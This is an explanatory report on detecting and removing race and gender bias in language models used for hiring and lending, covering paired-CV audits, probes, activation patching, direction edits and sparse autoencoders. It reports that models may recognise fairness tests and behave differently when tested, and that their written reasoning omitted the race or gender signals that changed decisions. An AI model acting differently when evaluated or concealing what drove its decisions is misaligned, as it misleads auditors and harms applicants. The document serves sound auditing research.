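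Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still be faithful, because any short account of a huge computation has to leave things out. When they sampled 16 chains of thought per question, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's suggestion rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. Sampling more hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the formatting. They also found that an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the chain of thought.

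The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is sound but doesn't help an auditor much. If each explanation has a one-in-ten chance of mentioning an applicant's sex, 16 independent explanations have an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once, but the lender normally reads only one. A mention of sex is a good reason to investigate, but its absence is only weak evidence that sex played no part.

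### Models that recognise a test

Two CVs that differ only in the name look like a test of bias, particularly when they appear in the same prompt. A model that detects the test might answer more carefully than it would in normal use.

In Lukk's study, each model had to divide $10,000 among several people asking for aid. When the requests differed only in names signalling race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, it split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. Part of this rise may be noise, because unequal splits produce some gap between groups by chance.

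Equal splits also have an innocent explanation, since people with identical needs should receive the same amount. Lukk points out that the models rarely split the money equally when otherwise similar requests differed in why the person needed help. But unlike race, the cause of someone's need could be a reason to give more or less.

In a better comparison, Vohra and Ravikiran found that their models always tied candidates who differed only in race, but also always tied those who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties therefore don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. When asked what the obvious race comparisons were for, the models described them in their own words as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did so just as often for the hobby comparisons, so the experiment can't show whether the ties came from recognising a test or from treating equal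 candidates equally.

How often models appear to recognize a fairness test depends on how researchers ask. When candidates differed in both race and qualifications, the models called the task a fairness test 70% of the time when choosing from a list of purposes, but only 2% of the time when answering in their own words. With the list, they gave that answer 74% of the time even for comparisons with no racial contrast.

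Other evidence comes from outside hiring:

- Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested six models on prompts about physical traits. Making the prompt look more like a gender-bias test changed the preferred pronoun in roughly half of cases, usually towards "they" and away from "he".
- Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, either stated people's race and gender in moral dilemmas or made models work them out from a logic puzzle. Decisions against the person described rose by 4.4 points with the puzzle, though three models shifted the other way. Solving a puzzle might also affect a decision for unrelated reasons.
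- *Value Leakage* is the most direct test. Telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias, but that bias came from the models' own values, not from anyone's race or sex.

Together, these results suggest that a fairness test can change the behaviour it measures. They don't show that recent models hide a large bias in hiring. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no racial gap in their disguised rankings, and with extra data they could rule out an average hiring penalty for Black candidates of more than about 0.05 places. The risk of a distorted test is still worth avoiding, and a company can avoid it fairly easily by testing with real CVs, one per request, in the prompt it uses every day.

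### What a company can monitor through an interface

The lender can't inspect the provider's weights, but it can see every prompt and answer. It should save both, along with the model's version and settings, and calculate selection rates by group, as it does for loans. These rates reflect the effects of proxies anywhere in the CV, which swapping names does not reveal, but they also depend on who applies.

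Paired prompts help separate the model's response to gender from other differences between applicants. The lender could take 500 recent CVs, make a man's and a woman's version of each, and send all 1,000 through its normal screening prompt. If the two versions get different decisions in about 6% of pairs, as with GPT-3.5 in the test of racial names, 500 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of three percentage points between men and women. Having the same chance with unmatched applicants would take about 4,300 men and 4,300 women. At $10 per 1,000 requests, the paired test costs $10, about a fifth as much as applying SHAP to the words of one CV. Detecting a gap of one point would take about 4,600 pairs and cost about $90.

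Some models answer the same prompt differently each time, so the lender should also send some identical CVs twice. If decisions change nearly as often between identical copies as between the men's and women's versions, most of the changes are noise. If the lender ranks several applicants in one prompt, it should shuffle their order.

Besides changing names, the lender can add a career break, change "technical lead" to "people manager", or make the writing less formal. Formality is easy to overlook, but in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, two models approved formally written loan applications 3 to 4 points more often. Their method works through an interface, so the lender could also use it to look for factors its staff had not thought to test.

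If the provider offers a dated version of the model, the lender should use that instead of a name that may later refer to a different model. The lender can keep a fixed set of test CVs and rerun them whenever the version or the prompt changes. If the provider withdraws the dated version, the lender should treat its replacement as a new model and repeat the tests before using it to screen applicants.

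## Looking for bias inside a language model

Paired CVs can show that a language model prefers men, but not how the preference arises inside it. To find out, an auditor needs the numbers the model computes while processing a CV. The lender could record these if it screened CVs with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, called activations. The activations depend on the text, while the model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, has 18 layers and 2,048 activations per token after each layer, so a CV of 500 tokens produces about 18 million activations.

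A single activation rarely means much, but a concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of activations. In the earlier example with two neurons, retail experience was (1, 0) and being a woman was (−0.5, −0.87). To measure how far an activation h points in a direction u of length 1, an auditor multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

⟨h, u⟩ = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂

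For a CV that shows only that the applicant is a woman, h is (−0.5, −0.87) and the reading is about 1. For a CV that shows only retail experience, the reading in the same direction is −0.5, although nothing in the CV indicates the applicant's sex. This interference arises because three concepts share two neurons. With 2,048 numbers, many more directions can be nearly at right angles to each other, so the readings interfere less.

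The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations over many prompts about men, do the same for women, and subtract one average from the other.

### Reading an attribute with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's activations. An auditor runs CVs from people of known sex through the model, saves the activations from one layer, and fits a logistic regression to predict sex from them. Repeating this for every layer and testing each probe on other CVs shows which layer's activations predict sex most accurately.

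Zhang and colleagues warn that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the attribute in its decisions. A model that predicts text has to keep track of people's sex to choose between "he" and "she", so a probe will probably find it in any competent model, fair or not. Suppose one activation represents an applicant's qualifications, another represents sex, and the model's score is 1 × qualifications + 0 × sex. A probe could read sex perfectly from the second activation, but changing that activation would never change the score.

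A flexible probe can itself compute an attribute such as sex, for instance by combining signs of a women's college and a career break that the model never combines. If a simple probe fails, the model may still represent sex in a form that the probe can't detect.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Patching tests whether particular activations affect the output. The auditor runs the model on two versions of a prompt, then runs one version again with some of its activations replaced by those from the other. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect as

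IE = m(x | a = a′) − m(x)

Here IE is the indirect effect, m is the output of interest, x is the original prompt, and a′ is the value that activation a takes in the other run. Suppose the model answers yes to a woman's CV with probability 0.40 and to the same CV with a man's name with probability 0.46. The auditor copies the activations for the name at layer 10 from the run with the man's name into the run with the woman's name, and the probability rises to 0.45. The indirect effect is 0.05, which is most of the 0.06 gap. If the probability had stayed at 0.40, those activations would not have caused the gap on their own, even if a probe could accurately read sex from them. Other activations might still carry the same information to the output.

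Zhang and colleagues describe a medical study by Ahsan and colleagues. Patching a male representation into a model's description of a patient changed "Ms." to "Mr." and changed the model's answer about whether the patient was at risk of depression from yes to no. Information about race was harder to isolate than information about gender because it was spread more widely through the early and middle layers.

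Patching every layer and token of a 500-token CV in Gemma 2B would take 9,000 extra runs. Marks and colleagues use a shortcut that estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation:

IE ≈ gradient of m × (a′ − a)

The simplest version needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass to calculate the gradients. It is an approximation, and it underestimated some effects in the earliest layers, so the largest effects are worth confirming with real patches.

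### Interview gaps in realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied these ideas to hiring. They took 111 real IT CVs, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The results are averages over the four instructions.

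In simple prompts the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps between groups were small. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some prompts they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 points to 11 when the prompt included details about Meta. Some gaps reached 15 points with particular instructions.

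Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Gao and colleagues found gaps in the same direction in newer models. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it.

The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when given the Meta details and asked for only a yes or no. An employer could hardly have predicted that asking for reasoning before the answer would remove the gap, or that adding the top-10% rule would bring it back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in the top-10% test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that rule.

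The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' justifications. The researchers also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 CVs where changing the demographic signal had reversed the decision, and none of it acknowledged race or gender.

Removing names did not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added a line about a college alumni network to anonymised CVs, naming either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one nearby (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

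### Editing the race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open-weight models so that every candidate had the same neutral reading for race and gender. For gender, let r₊ and r₋ be the average activations for men and women at one layer, and σ the standard deviation of each activation. The direction is

d = (r₊ − r₋)/(σ + 0.0001), scaled to length 1 to give u

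Dividing by σ stops activations that vary a lot from dominating, and the small constant prevents division by zero. The neutral reading b is halfway between the two groups:

b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩)

The edit moves each activation v along u until its reading equals b:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The model subtracts a similar term for race, and makes these edits at every layer and token.

Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (6, 8) for men and (3, 4) for women and vary equally. The difference is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The men's average reading is 10 and the women's is 5, so b is 7.5. Here is the edit for two versions of one CV:

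| | Activation | Reading along u | Edit | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man's version | (4.9, 8.2) | 9.5 | −2u = (−1.2, −1.6) | (3.7, 6.6) |
| Woman's version | (2.5, 5.0) | 5.5 | +2u = (1.2, 1.6) | (3.7, 6.6) |

If the rest of the model added the two numbers, the man's version would have scored 13.1 and the woman's 7.5 before the edit. After the edit, both would score 10.3. The scores match exactly because the two versions differ only along u. In a real model, the versions may also differ in other directions, and the edit would not remove those differences.

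Setting the reading to zero would be simpler, but it would turn both activations into (−0.8, 0.6), far from anything the later layers normally receive. In early trials, zeroing worked on two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

With the midpoint edit, gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions came from short invented scenarios, but the edit worked on real CVs. It also reduced the gap between colleges, which suggests that the models had been inferring race from them. However, Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal other things, such as prestige.

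The cost in general ability varied. These are scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

Where a model had shown no bias, the edit changed its average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. But MMLU doesn't measure how well a model judges CVs, so an employer would have to check that separately.

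The tests covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and most prompts had no detailed job description. The edit also targets the model's direct response to race and gender. If a model marks down candidates for career breaks regardless of gender, women who have taken them will probably still be at a disadvantage.

### When the edit depends on the prompt

An earlier study had much less success carrying an edit from one prompt to another. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, presented Gemma 2B with fictional applicants for university places and jobs, whose names suggested their race. The model accepted 62% of university applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names.

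The researchers used training, rather than subtracting averages, to find a set of directions, called a subspace, that represents the applicant's race. They trained it so that copying this part of the activations from one applicant's run to another's would have the same effect on the decision as copying the name. At the best layer, the effects matched in up to 85% of cases. The subspace had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, so it probably encoded information other than race.

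To reduce bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over a batch of applicants. Their bias score runs from 0, when race never changes a decision, to 50, when the model always accepts applicants from two racial groups and always rejects those from the other two. Averaging lowered the score from 13.54 to 5.75 for university places and from 8.55 to 5.31 for jobs. In the university test, averaging overcorrected, and Gemma accepted 63% of Black applicants and 57.5% of White ones.

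A low bias score can also mean the model has stopped working. In the hiring test, deleting the race subspace instead of averaging it made Gemma reject everyone, which gives a bias score of 0, the best possible. Some written instructions against bias had the same result. A plain request not to discriminate, however, raised the score for jobs to 20.34.

Averaging the subspace from the university test also reduced bias for jobs, cutting the score from 7.28 to 2.67, though at a different layer from the one used above. But when the researchers presented the same kind of university application as a bulleted list, averaging lowered acceptance rates from around 40% to 5% or less. Stating the applicant's race outright changed the original bias completely, with Gemma accepting only 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% to 71% of the other groups. Averaging the race subspace cut that bias score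 from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging all the activations at the same layer cut it to 5.05, so targeting the subspace added little.

Karvonen and Marks may have had better results because their models were about five to ten times larger, and larger models may represent race more consistently. Another possible reason is that they edited one direction per attribute at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions at a single layer and token. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so an organisation can't assume that an edit tested on one prompt will work on another.

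### Splitting activations into readable features

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to look for race and gender. A sparse autoencoder can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. It is a separate neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features, each with its own direction:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here v₁ is the direction of the first feature, f₁ is how strongly that feature is present, b is a constant, and ε is what the features don't capture. There are many more features than activations (64 times as many in the work by Marks and colleagues), but training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once.

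The two-neuron example shows why the penalty matters. A woman with retail experience who doesn't speak Spanish has the activation (1, 0) + (−0.5, −0.87) = (0.5, −0.87). Strengths of 1 for retail, 0 for Spanish and 1 for woman reproduce it, but so do 2, 1 and 2, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty selects the first set, which correctly leaves out Spanish, because its strengths add up to 2 instead of 5.

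People then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so the labels are judgements. The features are also incomplete. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, the uncaptured part ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in activations. Training takes a lot of computation, because each layer usually needs its own autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues add that a broad feature can absorb a more specific one, so a feature for women might hide one for mothers.

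### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features to repair a classifier that relied on gender. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could label them all correctly by detecting gender alone.

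The researchers used the patching shortcut to find the 67 features that most affected its answers. They read examples of each and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, such as features that promoted female-associated language. They set those to zero, then in a second version also retrained the classifier on the same biased data. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

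| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time. The repair worked almost as well as training on balanced data, but didn't require any balanced data. The researchers tried the same method with individual neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

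Removal alone works less well on larger models. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Removing features with the method from Marks and colleagues raised accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, to 73% and 77%. Retraining then raised it to 94% and 96%. A simpler classifier that could use only a few autoencoder features reached 90.5% and 95%, so much of the benefit may come from training on a limited set of features. Yin and colleagues also found a faster way to choose which features to remove, which cut the time on the larger model from 18 minutes to about two, including retraining but not the time people spent interpreting features.

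A person still has to decide what counts as irrelevant. Pronouns are clearly irrelevant to identifying professors, but a hiring model might have a feature for employment gaps, which raises the same question as career breaks did in the loan model.

### Separating stereotypes from knowledge

Removing all information about gender or race from a model could damage useful abilities, such as choosing the right pronoun in a translation. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether stereotypes can be removed without losing this information. They asked Gemma-2-9B to match names to a race or gender, a task with correct answers in their data, and to match occupations to a race or gender, a task that should have no correct answer. They then removed the 100 features in each layer that ranked highest, either by their effect on the output or by their correlation with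 a demographic group.

Choosing features by their effect worked best for race and gender. It reduced racial stereotyping by 34.2% but lowered accuracy at recognising race from names by 2.1%. It reduced gender stereotyping by 6.1% and raised accuracy at recognising gender from names by 0.8%.

The 6.1% reduction in gender stereotyping is small. The researchers measured stereotyping by KL divergence, the sum of P × log(P/R) over the groups, where P is the share of answers naming a group and R is that group's share in an even split. If a model calls 80% of engineers men, a 6.1% reduction in this measure would lower that share to about 79%. Gender stereotyping hardly changed for most individual occupations. For race, the removal reduced stereotyping of engineers and developers but increased it for janitors and carpenters.

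The same method backfired when the model was asked what level of education each occupation requires. The gap between its answers and US labour statistics grew by 75.5%, because it began answering "bachelor's degree" for almost every occupation. Choosing features by correlation instead reduced the gap by 30.7%. On race, however, choosing by correlation could lower name accuracy by as much as 14.5% while reducing stereotyping only a little. The most influential features often responded to formal or technical language rather than to mentions of race or gender, so a search for features labelled "woman" or "Black" would have missed them.

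### Localised, unstable and entangled

Editing bias out of a model would be easier if the bias were in a fixed part of the model that had no other function. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked for such a part in four older models (GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B). They studied "us versus them" bias, the tendency to continue a sentence more positively when it begins with "we" than with "they". Using a version of the patching shortcut, they ranked the connections between parts of each model by their estimated effect on this bias.

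In GPT-2 Small and Llama-3, the top 5% of connections accounted for at least 90% of the total estimated effect. However, patching the top 1% of connections reduced the measured bias by 3% in GPT-2 Small and 36% in Llama-3, compared with 2% and 10% for the same number of random connections. The top connections matter more than random ones, but calling the bias "localised" overstates how much of it they control.

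Further training could move the bias to different connections in the model. After training on the works of Shakespeare, which were unrelated to the test, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its 300 most important connections for positive statements about "us", but Llama-2 kept only 2%. After training intended to reduce the bias, Llama-3 kept none of its original 300, although it kept 84% of the connections for the combined bias.

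Patching also badly damaged the models' performance on tests of grammar, common sense and text prediction. Some of the drop in bias may therefore have occurred only because the models had become worse at language. Prama and colleagues treat patching as a way to diagnose bias rather than a fix to deploy. Karvonen and Marks's edit, which moved activations to a midpoint, reduced most models' performance only slightly. This doesn't contradict the patching result, because replacing whole connections is a much cruder change.

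### Use outside research

None of these studies reports a deployed hiring or lending system that uses such methods. Karvonen and Marks recommend that organisations consider editing a model's activations, while Shan and Mueller urge caution about doing so in practice. A company that uses a model through a provider's interface normally can't edit the activations itself, so the provider would have to do it.

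The lender could try this by running an open-weight model itself. The lender would find the sex direction with one set of CVs, apply the edit, and repeat its paired tests on other CVs, using its everyday prompt. It would also need to check that the edited model still distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones, because a model that rejected everyone would also show no gap between men and women. If the lender trains the model further or replaces it, it should find the direction again, because the old one may no longer correspond to sex.
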